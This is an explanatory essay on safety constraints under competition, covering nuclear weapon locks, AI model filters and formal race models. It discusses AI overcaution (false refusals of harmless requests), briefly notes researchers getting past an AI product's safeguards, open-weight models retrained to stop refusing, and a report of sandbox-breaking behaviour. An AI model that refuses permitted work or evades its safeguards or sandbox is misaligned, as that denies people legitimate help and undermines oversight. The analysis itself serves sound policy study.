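# When militaries and firms treat safety constraints as a competitive weakness

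## What safety constraints are and what they cost a competitor

A safety constraint is a device, rule, contract term or trained behaviour that stops operators from using a system in ways they otherwise might. For example, a coded lock on a nuclear missile keeps the crew from arming the warhead until higher authority releases a code. Similarly, safety training makes an AI model refuse to help a user make a pathogen more dangerous.

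Militaries and companies adopt many safety constraints. They also sometimes remove, work around or reject them, usually arguing that a constraint slows them down, costs them money or lets a less careful rival win. They are sometimes right. How long a constraint lasts under competition depends on how large a disadvantage it creates, who bears that disadvantage, and whether the rival bears it too.

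The forms differ in where the constraint sits. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks a machine or weapon from operating until set conditions hold, such as a guard that cuts the power to an industrial press when someone opens it. The lock on a nuclear weapon, or permissive action link (PAL), is a similar mechanism. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, includes weapon design features, operating procedures, security and safety rules under "use control". The manual's definition covers measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so a measure that only delays unauthorised use can count.

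Other constraints exist only as rules or agreements. Human control is the requirement that a person makes, or can stop, the decision to use force; US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. This requirement matters most for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A use restriction is a supplier's contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of its product. An AI supplier can back such a restriction by training the model to refuse those uses and by running filters on its own servers, but only while the model stays on those servers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train it to stop refusing.

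### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never work otherwise. Weapon designers call this difficulty, which recurs throughout this subject, "always/never." Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the US arsenal, titled a documentary about its safety work *Always/Never*. Burr (2014) reviewed the film for the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified US records.

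Preventing an unwanted launch conflicts with being ready to respond to an attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives two examples. Leaders can hand the ability to launch to lower-level commanders in advance, which speeds up the response to an attack but leaves fewer layers of authorisation between a mistake and a detonation. Or they can keep tight central oversight, which makes an unwanted launch less likely but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike on the weapons or the leadership.

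Adding checks of the same quality reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better check. Suppose a single check wrongly blocks one genuine order in a hundred and wrongly passes one false order in ten. If every order must pass two such checks, and they err independently, only one false order in a hundred gets through, but about two genuine orders in a hundred are blocked. A third check would let through even fewer false orders and block even more genuine ones.

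Arceneaux sorts nuclear states by whether they give up central control in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Russia and North Korea do so early in a crisis, and China does so late. Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, the political scientist whose 1992 book is the standard source for the dilemma, wrote a chapter in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022) on what might drive the choice. They expect a state to be more likely to delegate early if an enemy could destroy its arsenal on the ground, if a neighbour has a stronger conventional army, or if its doctrine is to use nuclear weapons first. The weaker competitor therefore has the most reason to see a lock as a handicap. Domestic instability should make early delegation less likely, since leaders then have more to fear from their own forces.

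### Three ways a constraint costs its owner

Delay is the most obvious disadvantage of a safety constraint, and it matters most where a rival can strike first. For a company, the delay usually comes before a product reaches the market. The AI company Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and goes to approved organisations. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filter blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that holding the model back until the filter could separate harmless questions from dangerous ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company avoided most of that delay by releasing Fable 5 with a filter that blocked harmless questions too.

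That bluntness is itself a disadvantage, because a constraint sometimes blocks a legitimate action. The *always* requirement fails whenever a genuine launch order does not go through. The equivalent in AI is an overcautious model rejecting a harmless request, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) and other papers call false refusal. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and blocked requests went to an older, less capable model.

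The safety constraints affected independent evaluators as well as paying customers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A firm in that position has no public score to show how capable its product is.

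Safety constraints also cost money and can reduce capability. In the month before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Those people could have been building something else. In the 1980s, weapons designers and safety experts wanted the W-88, a warhead for the submarine-launched Trident missile, to use an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Burr recounts that the Navy overruled them. The safer explosive was heavier, and the extra weight would have meant either a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. The Navy reviewed its handling procedures to make up for the added risk, though some experts thought dangers remained.

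### Real cost and believed cost

Most arguments about safety constraints mix their technical drawbacks with their effect on competition. An engineer can measure the technical drawbacks, in kilograms, seconds or points on a test, but people usually have to guess how much those drawbacks affect who wins. For example, the weight of the W-88's explosive was a fact, but it was much harder to check the judgement that a somewhat shorter range would have left the United States worse off against the Soviet Union.

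Even the technical disadvantage of safety constraints can change faster than opinion about it. AI researchers call the ability that a model loses in safety training a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this tax as max(0, J₀ − J₁), where J₀ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards. The tax is zero if the model does as well or better after training.

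*Safety Tax* (2025) reports tests of models that had been trained to reason step by step. That training had made them less safe. Safety training then restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the one that made the models safer also lowered their accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. A few months later, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer methods had reduced the loss, though a slight one remained.

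By November 2026 Sun and colleagues had a method that removes it. At each step of training, the program computes one adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two are compatible, it applies both. If they conflict, it first subtracts from the safety adjustment the part that points against the reasoning one:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

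Here gₛ and gᵣ are the safety and reasoning adjustments, and gₛ·gᵣ is negative when they conflict. The remaining safety adjustment does not harm reasoning, to a first approximation. Severe conflicts would also remove much of the safety training, so the method also selects the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. Models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer and kept their general reasoning ability. The method still costs money because it needs extra training data and a second AI model to grade the answers, but this is a smaller burden than the loss of capability it avoids.

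Safety filters have also become more efficient. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers increased computing use by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flags one in 2,000. It runs a light first check on every exchange, using signals the main model has already computed, and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more computation. Together, the checks use a fortieth as much computation as the group's own baseline design. That baseline used about 50 percent more than the earlier generation, so the new overhead is probably near 1 percent, if the 23 percent figure carries over. The new system was also harder to break than any other the group tested.

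Fable also blocks fewer harmless requests than it used to. The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55 percent fewer blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. An assessment of the handicap made in June would have been badly out of date by November. However, Fable 5 still was not usable for professional biology research or drug development after the August update.

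A constraint can also earn money by letting a company sell a model more widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer the model to all users because of its safeguards, so the fair comparison is often with a product that only a few approved customers may buy. Weak safeguards can also take a product off the market. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on both versions of the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the start of July. The company argued that the bypass had exposed nothing that weaker models could not do, but it still trained a stricter classifier, which wrongly flagged more routine programming work.

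People's views of a safety constraint depend as much on how serious they think the danger is as on how much they think the constraint will hinder them. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will see even a minor constraint as a pure loss. In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, briefed officials on the risk that fire could arm a nuclear weapon, and brought circuit boards that had burned in real accidents. A former colleague recalled that military officials thought there was "enough safety" already, and some years passed before the briefing affected the weapons in service.

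No single kind of evidence shows both how much safety constraints disadvantage a competitor and how much competitors believe they do. Formal models assume the disadvantage, archives omit what is still secret, and accident reports cover only the cases where removing a constraint ended badly. Battlefield and courtroom accounts come from parties with a stake in them. Laboratory tests show what an altered AI model can do but not who uses it, company policies record promises, and arms-control records omit undetected cheating.

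### Four responses to an unwanted constraint

A competitor that finds a constraint too burdensome can decline to install it, as the Navy did with the safer explosive. This option attracts the least attention because nothing has to be removed, and outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed the constraint. Whoever writes the specification usually makes this decision, often years before the system enters service.

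If an organisation installs a constraint and later disables it, an inspector who looks only at the design will find nothing wrong, because the device still appears in the drawings. Russia has locks on its nuclear weapons, but Arceneaux judges that its forces would probably remove them during mobilisation, early in a crisis. The locks would then be missing when the pressure to use the weapons was greatest.

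Sometimes users remove a safety constraint that the maker built into a product. Open-weight AI models make this easy, and "uncensored" versions, which no longer refuse harmful requests, circulate freely. The maker may have paid for the safety training and still have no control over what happens to it.

Finally, a customer can leave the product as it is and switch to a supplier without the constraint. The threat of switching gives customers much of their leverage in disputes over use restrictions, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic. It works only if another supplier will accept the business on looser terms. When one will, the careful supplier loses the sale and the customer still does what the constraint prohibited.

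The argument for a common floor, a minimum safety requirement that binds all competitors, is that none of them loses by meeting it. A filter that adds 23 percent to a company's computing bill is a handicap if its competitors don't run one, but closer to a shared cost of doing business if they all must. After the June shutdown, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, a position one would also expect from a firm already paying for heavy safeguards. A floor works best when customers shop around or builders would rather leave the constraint out. It does much less about a crew that disables a lock in wartime or a hobbyist who retrains a downloaded model at home, because someone would first have to find out what they had done.

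## What formal models of races predict about safety

A formal model of a race describes a rivalry with a few quantities and can be used to calculate what each side would choose in its own interest. Economists have studied patent races this way for decades. In models that include safety, a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and everyone may suffer if the winner took too few. The models give exact conditions under which competitors would keep a safety constraint, but some of those conditions reverse when the assumptions change.

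### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no direct effect, because the losers never switch a system on.

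A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and its system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e), since the leader's system works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard. To win instead, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. A win is worth 1 if the system works, so the laggard can expect slightly less than s − Δ. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

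s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it from a more general model and adds the laggard's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own.

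With a lead of 0.2, the formulas give:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the case shown in the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could expect 0.36 from losing and almost 0.4 from cutting its safety level to just under 0.4 and winning. The laggard would make the cut, and the leader would have to lower its own safety level in response.

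In this model, the leader keeps all its precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. The laggard is more reckless than the leader, which fits the expectation that weaker nuclear states have more reason to see locks on their weapons as a handicap. But the laggard never wins, so its recklessness does harm only by pushing the leader to take risks too.

### Information and the number of teams

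Armstrong and colleagues compare classes of races by drawing each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Cutting corners can decide the race when µ is small, but it gains a team little when µ is large, because differences in skill then usually decide the outcome. A larger µ reduces the risk in every version of the model.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both.

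In a two-team race, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, that chance rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), which is 1 in this example. When teams know their own capability, weak teams have a reason to gamble, but strong ones don't. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which is rare when µ is large. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams that are evenly matched will both cut safety.

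According to the paper's abstract, information increases the danger, but the detailed results are mixed. Ignorance of capabilities is never riskier than private or public knowledge, but which of those two is riskier can vary. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With public information and e = µ = 1, it rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. With private information and a large µ, extra teams can lower it, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is more useful, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

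### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant rather than enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

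Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because giving up safety does little to improve a competitor's chances when luck dominates. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The paper concludes that disclosure is useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. Late in a race, disclosure may show two rivals that they are nearly tied.

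In some formal models of races, either state can cause a disaster, not only the winner. If both run dangerous tests, each state's caution slows only itself, but part of the safety benefit goes to its rival. Both therefore take fewer precautions. A state that fears disaster also takes fewer precautions when it races a state that fears disaster less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, some of which fit it better than others. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it offers little evidence about safety precautions. The first atomic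 bomb fits the model more closely. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues were still worried when the first test went ahead.

A longer lead does not always make a race safer, although in the Armstrong model a wider gap can only lower risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back from early use unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

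### When a rule against corner-cutting helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of many rounds in which players tend to copy whatever strategy earns more. Unsafe development is v times as fast, but with probability p the player suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. The payoffs are simple when the final prize is close and far outweighs what players earn along the way. Two safe players share the prize, and each one's payoff is set to 1. A player who cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize, and takes it sooner, for an expected payoff of 2v(1 − p). If both cut corners, each expects v(1 − p). A safe player with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing.

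If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the payoffs are:

| Setback risk (p) | Cuts corners, rival is safe | Both safe | Both cut corners | Safe, rival cuts corners | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Safe |

At a setback risk of 0.6, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but if both cut corners, each gets a payoff of 0.6 instead of the 1 they would get if both showed restraint. At a risk of 0.7, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other restrains. Unsafe behaviour still spreads because restraint is the riskier choice. A player who thinks the rival is equally likely to show restraint or cut corners can expect a payoff of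 0.5 from restraint and about 0.68 from cutting corners.

The players are collectively better off safe when the setback risk p is greater than 1 − 1/v, or 0.33 in this example. Safe behaviour spreads without a rule when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. A rule against corner-cutting therefore helps the players only when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that range they are already careful, and below it the rule slows them all down for too little benefit. The range widens as more competitors join.

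If the prize is far off, the steady income from each round matters more and safe players do well. The dilemma can then reverse, with players settling on caution when they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

This is a formal case for the view that some safety constraints are harmful handicaps, and it is valid given the model's assumptions. However, "welfare" in the model means the players' average payoff. The results for short races still hold when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the average excludes harm to people outside the race. A regulator who cares about bystanders would want a rule at lower levels of risk than the model's results support.

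### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, look for ways to make restraint rational for AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Suppose a company thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability q. It should do the same if

q·a + (1 − q)·b > q·c + (1 − q)·d,

where a is its payoff when both restrain, b when it restrains alone, c when it alone cuts corners and d when both do. In a prisoner's dilemma no value of q is high enough. In an assurance game, which Askell and colleagues call a Stag Hunt, some value is.

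With the payoffs in the table above, a setback risk of 0.6 doesn't justify restraint even if a company trusts its rival completely. At 0.7, the company needs to be more than 82 percent sure that its rival will also show restraint, and at 0.9, 18 percent is enough. Anything else that makes corner-cutting less profitable, such as a fine or the loss of customers, also lowers the confidence a company needs. Companies could also raise the gains from joint restraint or reduce what a careful company loses when its rival cheats. Repeated dealings help too, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

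Companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, but some kinds of openness can be dangerous. "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, models information about how capable a rival is, which can reveal a close race. Information about whether a rival is keeping its precautions can build trust. An inspection that revealed only precautions would give this benefit without the danger, but in practice it may be hard to show an inspector a company's precautions without also revealing its capabilities.

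### How racers respond to greater danger

In most of these models, a more dangerous technology makes competitors more careful because they have more to lose. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) identifies an exception, in which a higher risk prolongs the race if the danger continues after the firms stop advancing. In the paper's baseline model, the danger ends when the firms stop, and a uniformly higher risk always shortens the race.

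Firms already living with a large risk have little expected future income left to protect. Suppose a firm discounts its future income at 5 percent a year and faces a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe. Raising that chance to 2 percent reduces the value of a steady income by about 14 percent. If the chance is already 20 percent, adding another percentage point reduces the value by only about 4 percent. The paper calls this a "nothing left to lose" effect. These firms hold back in response to how fast the risk grows as they advance, so a severe but constant risk doesn't stop them.

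Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to danger. They paired volunteers online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If the rival chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and if the rival chose Unsafe, it earned 2 instead of 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

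A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. After the opening round, they chose Unsafe in 64.0 percent of decisions in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

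The researchers predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful than the 60 percent group, but it wasn't. They also expected people with more appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to play differently, but found no significant relationship. The 10 percent group did take more risks than the other two. The researchers added that group after seeing that the first participants had not behaved as their original model predicted.

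The rules help explain why the danger had so little effect. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins by half a step, runs a 10 percent risk and can expect 99 points. The experiment therefore tests an extremely decisive race, the kind in which the models predict the most corner-cutting.

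The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and isn't very secure. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had been Safe. In a simpler version, the association was weak and in the opposite direction. The evidence that players responded to each other is stronger. In the simpler version, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, though the effect was smaller and only borderline significant in the type of analysis planned in advance. This fits an assurance game, in which each side's restraint depends on the other's.

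Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some players may have preferred the option that paid more each round. Two people playing for a few pounds are also in a very different situation from two companies or two armies.

### Spending cheaper safety on more risk

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which making safety measures less burdensome may not lead to safer products. AI developers have greatly reduced the burden of some measures, for example with filters that need less computing power and training methods that preserve a model's reasoning.

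Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the mechanism as risk compensation. Suppose a breakthrough halves the chance of an accident at a given level of performance, from 10 percent to 5 percent. A company can keep performance the same and accept the lower risk, or it can improve its product's performance until the risk returns to 10 percent. Drivers with seatbelts may compensate in a similar way, but usually only in part. Competition strengthens the incentive to trade safety for performance, and in the model it can eliminate the whole safety benefit. In rare cases the total risk even rises, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

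Safety improvements can't lead companies to speed up if they are already going as fast as they can, so any improvement reduces risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements do the most good among companies that care little about safety. Companies that were holding back may respond to an improvement by holding back less, and only a large improvement is certain to make them safer. A commenter on a forum post called *notes on risk compensation* doubted that anyone was holding back much, in which case safety research would be "purely good". The disagreement is about how much faster each company would go if it stopped worrying about safety, which outsiders can't easily observe.

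The result is more hopeful in the Armstrong model. Suppose each unit of safety reduces capability by k units instead of 1. The laggard must then give up Δ/k of safety to close the gap, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(ke). With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and an enmity of e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. One difference is that the prize has a fixed value in the Armstrong model. In Trager and colleagues' model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more from it, so it can always benefit from using the better tradeoff to increase capability.

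### When customers pay for safety

All these models assume that safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage, but customers often pay for it. In the law and economics research that Askell and colleagues review, buyers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it. A company that sells one also risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and tighter regulation. Anthropic claims that its safeguards let it offer a model to everyone, which would be an example of safety bringing in revenue. If such gains cover the whole cost of a precaution, k falls to zero, and every team in the Armstrong model chooses complete safety, however close the race is.

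Competitors may also have less reason to hurry than the models assume. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues accept that such advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first, and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

They reply that the point about customers covers only some kinds of harm. Buyers can't inspect a complex AI system any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and the developers themselves may not know how it will fail. Many of the people at risk aren't customers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the fault could also have endangered pedestrians and other drivers. A company can also discount a catastrophe that would cost more than it could pay.

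Competition can make a company provide less safety, even where customers reward it. The company will stop spending on precautions once the same money would earn more if spent on speed, and a close rival makes speed worth more. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customer pressure have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They don't test this against other explanations, such as rushing being a poor strategy in that industry.

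If they are right, the trade-off disappears for precautions that buyers can see and that protect the buyers themselves, but remains for those that mainly protect strangers or whose value shows only in a rare disaster. Locks on nuclear weapons and filters that block requests for help with pathogens are examples of the latter.

### What a model cannot show

A race model that scores each competitor as c − s, capability minus safety, assumes that safety puts a competitor behind. It therefore can't show that a particular constraint, such as a lock or a filter, does so.

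The quantities in these models have no units, and an enmity of 0.4 or a lead of 0.2 doesn't correspond to anything an observer could measure between two companies or governments. The formulas can show which way a change pushes the result, but they don't give a real probability of disaster. Even the direction depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as whether luck plays a large part or whether danger persists after a race ends.

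Players in these models usually know how much a precaution reduces performance, so the models leave out cases where a player misjudges this, such as a military that removes a lock because it overestimates the lock's effect on performance.

The models represent safety as a single number that each competitor chooses for itself, so they leave out constraints that crews or users remove later. They also assign each competitor one set of preferences, although people on the same side can disagree about whether a constraint is worth having, as the Navy and the weapons designers did over the W-88's explosive.

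## The archival record on nuclear weapon locks

The history of locks on US nuclear weapons is mostly a dispute within the United States, which race models leave out because they treat each competitor as a single player. Civilian officials and laboratory engineers wanted stronger safeguards, but many of the officers who had to be ready to fire the weapons saw a lock as one more thing that could fail.

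*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes much of this dispute from an insider's perspective. "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control, which Stevens worked on as an engineer for about three decades, mostly at Sandia. His account naturally favours the laboratory.

### Locks and protection against accidents

A permissive action link keeps a switch in a nuclear weapon's arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, so a thief, an ally or a disobedient crew can possess the weapon without being able to use it. Other devices protect against accidental detonation caused by fires, crashes and mistakes.

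One-point safety is a property of the bomb's design. If an accident sets off the conventional explosive around the nuclear material, the detonation will almost certainly start at a single point. Under the US standard that Stevens describes, the chance that this produces a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

Environmental sensors keep the arming circuit open until they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile or the long fall of a bomb. Elliott (2005) points out in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that they don't help if someone launches or drops the weapon by mistake. Strong links and weak links are meant to prevent detonation when the weapon itself is damaged. A strong link is a rugged switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators and closes only on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to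 produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon can't detonate without, designed to fail in a fire or crash before the strong link does.

Locks and accident safeguards need different timing. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A lock should open soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two in separate hardware and separate departments. Engineers can also set a numerical limit on accident risk, but a lock's protection depends on who is attacking it and how long they have. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, notes that officials rate each lock by how long it would take to bypass.

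The earliest bombs needed no locks in peacetime because their nuclear material was kept in a separate capsule, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The bomber's crew inserted the capsule during the flight. In 1957 the military began to receive weapons with the material sealed inside, which used it more efficiently and took less preparation. The new design also removed a very strong safeguard, which engineers had to replace with switches and locks.

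### Custody in NATO and the order of June 1962

In 1960 the United States began to send more nuclear weapons to Europe. Some were to stay in the custody of US troops until a war, when allied forces would deliver them. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites that December and came back highly critical of the custody arrangements.

Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory went with them as scientific adviser. He had recently seen a Sandia briefing on a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses. Sandia had been looking for accident safeguards that would work on demolition charges, which don't move in a distinctive way that a sensor could detect. Agnew realised that the same switch could stop anyone without the code from using a weapon.

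Three high-level committees studied nuclear weapon locks in 1961. Some of the studies recommended no lock, on the grounds that guards and procedures were enough. The armed services also objected to the name "prescribed action link" and had it changed to "permissive action link". According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the military opposed the locks because officers resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust them and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable.

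On June 6, 1962, President John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for the US nuclear weapons deployed in NATO. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million, and its laboratories were to develop stronger locks. The order didn't cover missiles or bombers based in the United States. In a declassified passage that Bellovin quotes from the supporting papers, the author acknowledged that the equipment had limitations but expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against "individual psychotics" and to deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis.

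Reliability and security were both reasonable worries. The first switch made enough noise that Sandia's engineers wondered whether someone could work out the code by listening. The National Security Agency tried for about two weeks and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer, wasn't satisfied and found a way to do it. Sandia later set up a group to attack its own designs, a practice it called "blackhatting".

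The laboratory also sent engineers to Europe to help the troops with the equipment and codes. Stevens recalls extreme resentment there. Some officers believed that civilians had forced the locks on them and that the hardware was unreliable enough to endanger their missions. The engineers reduced the hostility by dealing with practical problems on the spot and sending suggestions for design changes back to Sandia, but Stevens knew people who still felt it long afterwards.

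According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then put more tactical weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. If so, the locks let commanders do more with the weapons. Bellovin's account is a later summary, not a record of what the generals said at the time, but it fits the military situation, because NATO expected a large Soviet armoured attack and the weapons closest to it were the easiest to capture.

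### The slow spread of locks

Twelve years after Kennedy's order, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons still had no locks. Bellovin writes that some of these were in Greece or Turkey, which nearly went to war with each other over Cyprus that year. He also describes an apparent standoff over US nuclear weapons between the army and the air force of one of those countries. The remaining tactical weapons got locks about two years later. In 1981, half the locks in service were still mechanical combination locks.

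Stevens reports that by mid-1965 Sandia had finished several more advanced use-control projects, some designed to resist tampering. It shelved them to wait for a customer, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the delay.

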